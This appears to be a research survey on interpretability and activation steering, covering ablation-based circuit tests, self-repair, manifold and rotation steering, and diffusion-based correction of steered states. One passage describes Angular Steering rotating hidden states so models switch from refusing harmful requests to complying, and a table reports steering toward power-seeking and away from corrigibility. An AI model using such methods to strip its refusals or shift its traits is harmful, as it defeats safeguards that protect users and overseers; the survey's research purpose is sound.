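The main finding holds under both zero and mean ablation: circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components, which are barely specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The agreement was weaker in some cases, such as the two Llama models, where the necessity of the neuron circuits from RelP fell from just under 0.5 with zero ablation to 0.36 and 0.39 with mean ablation.

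These results look much more stable than those of Miller and colleagues, probably for two reasons. Li and Subramani ablate the circuit itself, which is a small part of the model, whereas a faithfulness test ablates nearly everything else. They also subtract the damage caused by ablating a matched random set or another task's circuit, which should cancel out much of the general harm from strange values. So comparisons between circuits may be fairly safe even where a single score isn't. The agreement doesn't show that the ablated states were natural, because zeros and means could both push the model off its usual states in similar ways.

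### When later layers make up for a deletion

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is. Self-repair has the opposite effect, because later components partly compensate for the ablated one.

To detect it, researchers compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's logit through the final layer, with everything else fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the component and recompute the later layers. The total effect is often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation also removes an input to later layers.

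*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers partly compensated for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. Resampling the output of one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. In one example, ablating layer 18 caused layer 20 to take over part of its role. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

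Some researchers had suspected that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so makes backups useful. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain backups in general. The paper suggests that training might sometimes break components by accident, a kind of "natural dropout", but this is a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, and ablating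 a useful head sometimes raised the logit of the right answer.

Part of it occurred even for heads in the last layer of a model with no attention heads or MLPs after them. Only the final normalisation was left to react. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

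Suppose the logit is 15 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If the residual stream also becomes about 2% shorter, so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half of the head's direct effect. At a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08, and the head would appear to have been lowering it.

The residual stream usually becomes shorter after ablation, because a head that supports the right answer tends to point in the same direction as the other components. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most, the residual stream became shorter on 90.66% of tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This order makes sense because zero ablation removes the head's output without replacing it, mean ablation replaces it with a short vector, and resampling replaces it with one about as long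 as the original.

Across models, normalisation compensated for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also give 30% as normalisation's share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They limited the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100, and they advise reading the number as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

Much of the remaining compensation comes from a few MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

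### Normal redundancy or a reaction to a strange state?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. The normalisation result made them more cautious, and they now consider it possible that many cases of self-repair are side effects of pushing a model off its usual distribution. That result doesn't quite support this explanation. A residual stream that is 2% shorter is probably well within the natural range, and normalisation would rescale any state of that length in the same way. The rescaling is therefore a side effect of the ablation that doesn't require an unnatural state.

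There is now better evidence that the subtraction by later layers is part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream in runs without intervention. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other out. The average cosine between their outputs was about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, while layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. The pattern was absent early in OLMo 7B's training but present by 21% of the way through, so the model learned it.

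They also multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2, and the next layer's opposing response grew or shrank almost in proportion. The response changed even when the factor was close to 1, whereas a reaction to unnatural states would be expected only when the factor was far from 1. If a layer always subtracts part of what the previous layer added, deleting the first contribution also deletes the subtraction, which explains the small damage without a repair mechanism.

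At a factor of 0, however, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the deleted contribution, especially early in the network. If the layer had only stopped opposing that contribution, the cosine would be about zero, so the layer must also have replaced part of it. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme factors create states that never occur in ordinary use, and that this compensation may be unrelated to the normal correction. Correction between neighbouring layers also cannot explain all self-repair. This correction is absent on average in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, and it is strongest in the first two thirds of a network, while Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair mostly in later layers.

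The backup heads look more like ordinary redundancy. In GPT-2 small, some heads start copying the right name only after researchers ablate the name movers, which come earlier. But on general text these heads also copy names without ablation, and they do so on the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing, so ablating that head leaves the signal in place for the next one. They add that this explanation must be incomplete, since some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

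On this evidence, much of self-repair is probably normal mechanisms working on a changed input, but nobody has measured how much depends on the state being unnatural. Researchers could test this by gradually reducing a head's output and measuring the compensation at each step. The compensation is likely to be normal if it grows in proportion to the reduction from the start. Compensation that appears only near full deletion would suggest a reaction to an unusual state.

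Self-repair may do limited harm when the goal is to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effects rarely changes which components are selected, although borderline ones can be misclassified. Self-repair matters more when a researcher reports the size of an effect, or concludes from a small effect that a component does nothing. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. Fixing the factor removes the self-repair caused by normalisation, but later heads and neurons can still compensate.

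## Can steering follow the curve of the manifold?

On the weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the empty centre. Steering could instead follow the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday, staying among natural states. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this, which they call manifold steering, and found that the outputs along the way looked much more like the model's ordinary ones than under straight-line steering. But they chose concepts whose shape they knew in advance, and attempts to steer without that knowledge have had mixed results.

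### Fitting a curve and moving along it

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks with a fixed set of answers: weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters and ages. The procedure for each task is as follows:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the hidden state at layer 28 and the last token.
2. Use PCA to reduce the states from 4,096 dimensions to 64.
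3. Average the states of all prompts with the same correct answer. This gives one centroid for each weekday, month, letter or age.
4. Give each centroid a coordinate u. For weekdays and months, u is the centroid's angle in the plane of the top two principal components. For letters and ages, it is the answer's place in the sequence.
5. Fit a cubic spline s(u), a smooth curve that passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
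6. Move u in small steps from the first answer's coordinate to the second's, and compute the point s(u) at each step.
7. Convert each point back to 4,096 dimensions, write it into the model at the last token, and let the remaining layers run. Whatever the prompt's own state contained outside the 64 dimensions stays in place.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the two centroids, u₀ and u₁ their coordinates, and t a number that runs from 0 to 1. The two kinds of steering are then

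- linear: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- manifold: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Linear steering interpolates between the states, and manifold steering between their coordinates. Both replace the prompt's state, or a large part of it, with π(t), whereas steering usually adds αv to that state.

A method for text-to-image models stays closer to the usual kind. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an encoder e estimates how far along a learned curve γ the state x lies, and steering adds

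γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

to x. The added vector depends on the starting point, but x keeps its own offset from the curve. If γ is a straight line, the formula reduces to αw for a fixed direction w, which is ordinary steering.

### Three ways to measure the length of a path

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points, and which path is shortest depends on how one measures length. A metric G(h) sets the cost of moving at each state h, so that a small step dh has length √(dhᵀG(h)dh). Wurgaft and colleagues define three metrics:

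- flat: G(h) = I
- density: G(h) = (a·e^(−E(h)) + b)⁻¹I
- pullback: G(h) = J(h)ᵀgJ(h) + εI

The flat metric costs the same everywhere, so its geodesics are straight lines and give linear steering.

In the density metric, E(h) is low where natural states are common, and a and b are positive constants. The metric makes a step longer in an empty region than in a dense one. On the weekday circle, the path along the circle from Monday to Thursday has length 2.69, and the straight line has length 1.95. If a step off the circle counts as twice as long as a step on it, the straight line has length 3.90 and the geodesic follows the circle. If a step off the circle counts as only 20% longer, the straight line has length 2.34 and is still the shortest path. Whether the geodesic follows the manifold therefore depends on the constants. Wurgaft and colleagues move along the fitted spline and treat it as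 the geodesic of a suitable density metric, without estimating a density or searching for the geodesic.

The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the output. J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state, g is a metric on outputs, and ε is small. For outputs they use the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions p and q,

(1/√2)‖√p − √q‖

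In the weekday task, the output has eight entries (seven days and "other") that add up to 1. At any one state, at most seven independent directions out of 4,096 can therefore change the output to first order. Movement in the remaining directions, the behavioural null-space, adds almost no length under the pullback metric, so a path can be short under this metric and still run far from natural states. The density and pullback metrics need not agree, and whether they do in a real model is an empirical question.

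### Smoother outputs along the way

To compare states with outputs, the researchers fitted a second spline to the model's average output for each correct answer. The table summarises the three comparisons they made.

They first correlated the distances between concepts along the output curve with distances between the hidden states, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Next they steered between pairs of answers through 50 intermediate points and summed an "energy" over those points. The energy of an output p is its Bhattacharyya distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) from the nearest output q on the output curve, so a low energy means the output looks natural. Finally, they reversed the experiment by picking a path along the output curve and searching for hidden states that produce it. They used R² to measure how closely those states follow the activation curve.

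| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Distance correlation, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² of the states found in reverse | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

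Linear steering had 2.6 to 3.0 times as much energy as manifold steering. When manifold steering was used to go from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. With linear steering, it jumped between distant answers, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the linear path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

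The energies are easier to judge when converted to leaked probability, the share m of an output's probability that goes to tokens the nearest natural output never uses. If this leak is the output's only fault, its distance from that natural output is −½ log(1 − m). On weekdays, the average distance per point is equivalent to a leak of 3.7% for linear steering and 1.4% for manifold steering. On ages, the equivalent leaks are 42% and 19%. So linear steering did little harm on weekdays, but even manifold steering gave quite unnatural outputs on ages.

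The mild effect on weekdays fits the evidence for plateaus around natural states. It also fits the hypothesis in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers move altered states towards regions that give coherent text. The jumps look much like the sudden switches that other researchers saw when they interpolated between two unrelated prompts.

### Two routes to the same place

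Both paths lead to the same centroid. The weekday and letter tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, so their states vary around the mean in at most 48 and 47 directions. Reducing them to 64 dimensions therefore loses nothing, and the two methods' end states should be identical apart from rounding. Months and ages have 84 and 909 prompts, so the reduction can lose information. On these tasks, linear steering replaces the whole state, while manifold steering replaces only the part within those 64 dimensions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the path's shape from the effect of how much of the state each method replaces.

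Any gain from following the curve is therefore at the points in between. To change the model's answer from "Monday" to "Thursday", one can steer straight to Thursday's centroid, and passing through Tuesday has no advantage. The curve could help with an intermediate value, such as an age of 50 when only the states for 20 and 80 are known. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the spline through a centroid for every age, so they already had the state for 50. A harder test would leave some ages out of the fit and check whether the curve still produces their states.

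The energy also depends on which outputs count as natural. It measures how closely an output resembles the model's outputs on this one task, which are only some of the outputs the model produces naturally. If the model gives Monday and Thursday equal probability, its output is about 0.35 from the output curve, while an equal split between Monday and Tuesday may lie right on it. Yet a prompt about a shop that opens only on Mondays and Thursdays could well produce the first split without any intervention.

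The distance correlations are less impressive than they look. Suppose the 91 ages were at random, roughly equidistant points in both spaces, and we drew a curve through them in order. The distance along either curve would be nearly proportional to the number of years between two ages, so the distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly. The straight-line distances would all be about equal, so they would be uncorrelated. For letters and ages, the correlation of 0.999 is therefore mostly a result of the researchers putting the centroids in the same order on both curves. The result for weekdays and months is more informative because their order around the loop came from the hidden states.

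The reverse test is the most surprising result, since many different hidden states should be able to produce the same output. But the researchers searched only within the top 32 principal components of natural states and kept the other 4,064 dimensions at the prompt's own values, which excludes most unnatural routes. On months, letters and ages, they also penalised states whose length differed from that of the endpoints, to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". This suggests that a freer search can find unnatural states that give natural outputs. The R² also does not measure deviation in directions along which the manifold path barely varies.

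But the search started from the straight line and had to leave it to approach the curve. The result is good evidence that natural outputs go with states near the curve, within the directions that natural states use most. It doesn't show that natural outputs occur only near the curve in the full space.

Wurgaft and colleagues also propose using the curves in causal analysis. Sutter and colleagues had shown that an unrestricted alignment map can make almost any network appear to implement any algorithm. A map whose coordinates come from a manifold fitted to natural states would be much more constrained, which might rule out such degenerate maps. The steering experiments don't test this idea.

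### Grids and a car in a valley

A second group of experiments used a concept with two dimensions. The researchers placed arbitrary words such as "film" and "rain" on a 5 × 5 grid and prompted Llama with a 2,048-word random walk from square to square. A model that has learned the grid from this prompt can predict which words may come next. The researchers fitted a curved sheet to Llama's hidden states and steered across it. When they moved along one coordinate, the model's predictions moved along the grid in that direction and hardly at all in the other. Linear steering again made the predictions jump from one end to the other.

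Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. These tests are stronger than the weekday test in one respect, because the model can't have learned the arrangement of the words during training. But the researchers again supplied the true positions as coordinates, so they didn't have to discover the shape.

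A smaller experiment tested Llama 3.1 70B on adding days to a weekday. The model was less certain when the number of days was larger, as in 18 days after Monday. The researchers found a separate circle of weekdays in the activations for each range of numbers, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle kept the days in order, and circles for larger numbers gave more uncertain answers. Moving between circles might therefore be a way to adjust a model's confidence.

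The last experiment used a video model that predicts the next frame of a simulated car trying to climb out of a valley. The distance correlation was 0.99 along the curve but only 0.06 in a straight line, because the model represents the two ends of the track by similar states. However, the researchers computed the "outputs" in this comparison from the hidden states, not from the model's predictions. They used the distances between a hidden state and the average state for each position to produce a distribution over positions. Both sides of the comparison come from the same states, so their agreement is nearly circular.

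The predicted frames are better evidence. Along the straight line, the car looked blurred or seemed to be in more than one place, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill. The published frames cover one pair of positions.

### Steering an estimate of a mean

Unlike weekdays, numerical estimates have natural intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and standard deviation from the output. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the hidden states traced a curve.

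They then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway there, the output should have a mean of 500 and still have a standard deviation of 100. Linear steering reached that mean but made the distribution much wider. Steering along a spline through the average states kept the standard deviation close to 100. The paper shows both results only in plots.

Linear steering doesn't have to widen the distribution. After the last layer, only a normalisation and a linear map remain, so averaging two states roughly averages their log probabilities. For a normal distribution, the log probability of x is

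−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

Averaging this formula for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives exactly the formula for μ = 500 with the same σ. A model whose output distributions were perfectly normal could therefore represent the mean along a straight line.

One possible reason for the widening is that the model's tails are too flat. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the log probability at 400 from the mean is 8 below the peak. If the model's log probability there is only 5 below, then in the average of the two outputs, the values at 300 and 700 are only 0.5 below the value at 500, instead of 2. A normal distribution that falls this slowly has a standard deviation of 200.

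This model also passes through wide distributions when it moves from one belief to another without steering. When a list's mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's mean soon followed, but its standard deviation grew and took about 300 tokens to recover. So although linear steering takes the state outside the class with a standard deviation of 100, it may not take it outside the region that the model visits without steering.

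Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes, classifiers that predict the mean from a hidden state. Moving along the difference between two probes widened the distribution again. Gradually changing from one probe's direction to the next preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between 300 and 500. The researchers limit their conclusions to numerical settings.

### Learning the geometry without labels

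The spline requires a label for every prompt and a decision about whether the curve is open or closed. Norm-preserving rotation requires neither, but it follows a circle whatever the shape of the concept's manifold. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) examines this kind of rotation across seven models.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learn the metric instead. They train an encoder φ, a small network that turns each hidden state into a short vector, so that distances between these vectors match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. With J_φ as the encoder's matrix of derivatives, the metric is

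J_φᵀJ_φ + εI

This is an approximation to the pullback metric that takes little compute. To find a geodesic, an optimiser starts with points on the straight line between two centroids and moves them until the path is as short as possible. Training requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. The tests, however, use labelled centroids as endpoints.

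The researchers repeated the four tasks with Llama 3.1 8B at the same layer. In the table, the energies measure how unnatural the outputs are along the path, and the probabilities are for the intended answer at the end of the path.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
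| Energy, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability, line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Final probability, learned metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The learned metric steered most strongly on all four tasks. It gave the most natural outputs on the two tasks with few possible answers and the least natural ones on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues argue that the other two methods score well on naturalness for letters and ages partly because they barely move the model from its starting point.

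The comparison is unequal, as they acknowledge, because their method replaces all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, while the line and the spline replace only 64. They also trained encoders within the 64 dimensions, and none of the 22 encoder-task combinations they ran steered better than the straight line. This suggests that replacing the whole state matters more than the learned geometry. They leave the obvious control, a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions, to future work.

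That control would also help to interpret another of their tests, in which they computed the exact pullback metric for weekdays by differentiating through the last few layers of the model. The resulting paths differed from those of the learned metric by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They conclude that the encoder can stand in for the exact metric, which takes about 3 minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. But both searches started from the same straight line. If neither moved far from it, the paths would agree even if the encoder were poor.

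These results are also the closest thing to a replication of Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison, and they don't reproduce the spline's large advantage. When both methods replaced the same 64 dimensions, the spline's energy was equal to the straight line's on weekdays, slightly higher on months and ages, and 11% lower on letters. The results do partly reproduce the orderly transitions. On ages, 95% of the values between the start and the end became the model's top answer somewhere along the spline, and on months 82% did.

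Neither method really steered the model on the weekday prompts, since a weekday was the most probable token at fewer than 5% of the points. This may be because Oozeer and colleagues added paraphrases, which turned 49 weekday prompts into 1,029. The states for these prompts probably vary in many more than 64 directions, and steering leaves whatever lies outside those 64 as it was in the original prompt.

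This can't be the full explanation, because on months and ages the intended answer did become the most probable one at the end of every path. Those are also the two tasks where Wurgaft and colleagues' linear steering replaced more of the state than their manifold steering did. That difference may have contributed to the original gap or hidden part of it. Comparing both paths under both replacement rules would show which.

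### Curveball steering

Steering usually targets behaviors such as refusal or sycophancy rather than weekdays or ages, but Wurgaft and colleagues leave those behaviors to future work. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests traits such as power-seeking and rudeness, whose shape nobody knows beforehand. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which works like ordinary PCA but first expands each state into products of up to two or three of its coordinates. A straight line in the expanded space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

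If φ now stands for the map into this space, φ⁻¹ for an approximate way back, and z for the direction between the averages of two contrasting classes, the steered state is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The part in square brackets restores what the state loses when it is mapped there and back. With products of degree one, the method reduces to steering with ordinary PCA.

To show that the space of hidden states is curved, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the states and divided the geodesic distance between two states by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1. But in the printed formula, the geodesic distance is on the scale of the hidden states, while the straight-line distance is on the scale of the autoencoder's compressed codes. If decoding stretches a flat space threefold, every ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't by itself show curvature,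 though differences in the ratio between concepts may still be meaningful.

The table compares the strongest effects of the two methods in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points. The other rows give the increase in the score out of 100 that a language model gave the text.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
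|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had a stronger effect than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons and a weaker effect in five, with one tie. It did best on multiple-choice questions, but in Llama it had the weaker effect on three of the four traits in free text. Linear steering hardly worked on any of the multiple-choice questions in Phi, so a different layer or range of coefficients might have narrowed the gap there.

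These scores measure how strongly a trait appears, not whether the text stays fluent, so they don't test the main reason for following a manifold, which is to avoid damaging the output. Raval and colleagues came closer to testing this with artificial data, placing two classes of points on spheres in a 512-dimensional space and varying the curvature. At high curvature, Curveball strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear steering did. But the steering coefficient is a distance in the original space for one method and in the expanded space for the other, so equal coefficients don't mean equal movement.

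The researchers also looked for a way to predict when Curveball will help. In Llama, Curveball moves each state by a different amount, and they checked whether this amount grows with the state's distance from its counterpart in the other class. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three multiple-choice traits on which Curveball did better, and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it did worse. This correlation may therefore help predict when Curveball works, but the evidence comes from a few traits in one small model.

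### Routes between personas

Personas are a harder test because they vary in many ways at once and have no obvious order. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave about 2,000 character descriptions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each persona's hidden states over 40 questions and estimated that the averages vary in 15 to 23 dimensions.

They connected each persona to its nearest neighbours instead of fitting one smooth surface, and used the shortest route through this network as the geodesic. Steps count as longer in directions in which personas rarely differ. To steer between two personas, they smoothed the route and added points along it to the hidden state.

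They first tested whether these distances predict behaviour. The task was to tell which of two personas behaves more like a third, so guessing would be right half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along the route through the network was right in 68.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance. The gains in the other two models were 5.5 and 5.1 percentage points. Part of the improvement doesn't depend on curvature, since Mahalanobis distance, which only rescales a flat space, reached 64.3% in Llama.

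Xu, Xu and Wu also report that steering along these routes gives more coherent intermediate personas than linear interpolation. The improvement appears mostly where the route is much longer than the straight line. One of their measures, closeness to observed personas, is biased towards the method because the routes run from one observed persona to the next. Their comparisons on outside benchmarks and human ratings of naturalness don't have this problem.

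## Can a steered state be corrected without knowing the concept's shape?

Fitting a curve requires labelled examples along the concept's whole range, and for behaviours such as refusal, nobody knows what shape to fit. Several remedies are meant to work without knowing the shape. The simplest rotate the state without changing its length. More elaborate ones use data to learn where natural states lie, or which changes leave the text fluent.

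### Rotation instead of addition

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of a state. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate part of the state instead. They pick a plane with perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂. The first is the difference-of-means vector for a behaviour, and the second captures how that vector varies across layers. If p is the part of the state h that lies in the plane, the steered state is

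h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

The part in the plane ends up at the angle θ, whatever its angle was before, and the rest of the state doesn't change.

Spherical steering turns the whole state towards a unit vector s. Let r be the length of h, q the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s, and γ the cosine that the steered state should have with s. Then

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) q)

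In two dimensions, let h = (3, 4) and s = b₁ = (1, 0), so the state h has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with s. Spherical steering with γ = 0.8 moves h to (4, 3), keeping its length at 5, and angular steering with θ = 36.9° gives the same result. Reaching the same cosine by addition requires adding 2.33 along s, which gives (5.33, 4) with length 6.67. Unlike addition, rotation also shrinks the second coordinate, from 4 to 3.

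The two rotations differ in more than two dimensions. If the state is (3, 4, 12), angular steering in the plane of the first two coordinates gives (4, 3, 12). Spherical steering with γ = 0.8 gives about (10.4, 2.5, 7.4), so every component orthogonal to s shrinks by 38%. Angular steering cannot move a state by more than twice the length of p, and p is probably a small part of a state with thousands of dimensions.

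Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They rotated the normalised copies that the attention and MLP blocks read, not the residual stream itself. As the target angle moved through the full circle, the models changed from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Accuracy on six small benchmarks stayed close to normal at most angles, except in Qwen 2.5 3B, where it fell between 160° and 280°. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

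Both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text when every state was rotated. An adaptive version, which rotates only states with a positive component along b₁, largely avoided this. So keeping a state's length constant doesn't guarantee fluent output. It doesn't keep the state on the manifold either. If the weekday circle had its centre at (5, 0) instead of the origin, Monday would be at (6, 0). Rotating it by 90° around the origin would move it to (0, 6), which is 6.8 from the nearest point of the circle.

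Other methods also limit which states they rotate, or how far they rotate them in one step. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a version of spherical steering by You and colleagues that rotates a state only if it is close enough to the opposite of the target direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) splits the rotation into several short arcs and recomputes the direction before each one.

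### Does the length matter?

The usual argument for rotating a state is that its direction encodes the concept, so there is no reason to change its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the full state, from the state rescaled to length 1, and from the length alone.

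The first two kinds of classifier never differed in accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they detected truthfulness with 81.6% and 81.1% accuracy. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The agreement between the first two is weaker evidence than it seems. At the layer tested, the lengths of the last prompt states typically varied by only 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models, so rescaling them changed little. The result was the same in Gemma 2 9B, where the lengths varied by about 53%, and length alone scored near chance. These two findings support the claim much better, at least for these concepts.

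The study then held the angle fixed and varied the length by multiplying the spherically steered activation by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and the table gives it as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The task gain is the improvement in the steered behaviour, in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task gain, same length | Task gain, length × 1.2 |
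|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that a state's angle controls the concept and its length controls stability. In practice, though, a smaller angle helps far more than a longer state. At γ = 0.7, making the state 20% longer cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity is still 83 times its normal value, so the model is hardly usable. At γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the task gain, the length makes almost no difference.

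They suggest that a longer state has more room for information besides the concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because these models normalise the state before each block, so the next block receives the same input at either length. The length matters only when the block adds its output to the residual stream, since a longer state gives that output less weight. At large angles, giving later blocks' outputs less weight improved the results, which suggests that those outputs were part of the problem. If later blocks mainly repaired the steered state, the results should have got worse.

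Two other comparisons show that keeping a state's length is neither necessary nor sufficient. Adding a fixed vector gave almost the same results whether or not the original length was restored afterward. Rotating every state by the same angle also preserves the length, but it raised perplexity much more at high strengths.

The attention sink may explain the second result. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's state can be far longer than the others. Adding a vector as long as an ordinary state turns a state 50 times that length by only about 1°, while a rotation turns it by the same angle as any other state. A rotation may therefore disrupt the sink, while a fixed vector leaves it almost intact. The study didn't test this explanation.

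*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers models away from harmful answers. Rotating the states, which preserves their length, scored higher on safety than a matched additive update. Both methods left the states of harmless prompts mostly unchanged. Whether rotation or addition works better may depend on the task and on how far the states have to turn.

### Adding noise and removing it

Keeping the length right uses very little knowledge about natural states. Luo and colleagues try to learn their whole distribution. Their Generative Latent Prior is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and its training data are hidden states instead of images. They ran Llama on web text and collected one billion states from a middle layer. During training they mix each state z₀ with random noise ε,

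z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

where t is between 0 and 1. The network sees z_t and t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the state to the noise. Starting from pure noise and moving against this direction in small steps produces a new, realistic state.

To correct a steered state, they start this process partway:

1. Add the steering vector to the hidden state as usual.
2. Rescale every coordinate so that natural states have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
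3. Mix the result with noise in equal parts, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise in about 20 steps, down to t = 0.
5. Undo the rescaling and put the state back into the model.

Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct the state more, but preserves less of the steering. The procedure comes from image editing, where it turns a crude edit into a realistic picture.

A simplified case shows what the correction does. Suppose that natural states follow a normal distribution, and that they have variance λ along some principal direction after the rescaling. With a perfect diffusion model, a steering displacement d along this direction shrinks on average to

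d√(λ / (λ + 1))

The correction keeps 95% of the displacement when λ = 9, 71% when λ = 1 and only 10% when λ = 0.01. It therefore keeps most of the displacement in directions where natural states vary widely and removes most of it in directions where they hardly vary. It also removes the prompt's own information in the same proportions and replaces what it removes with noise.

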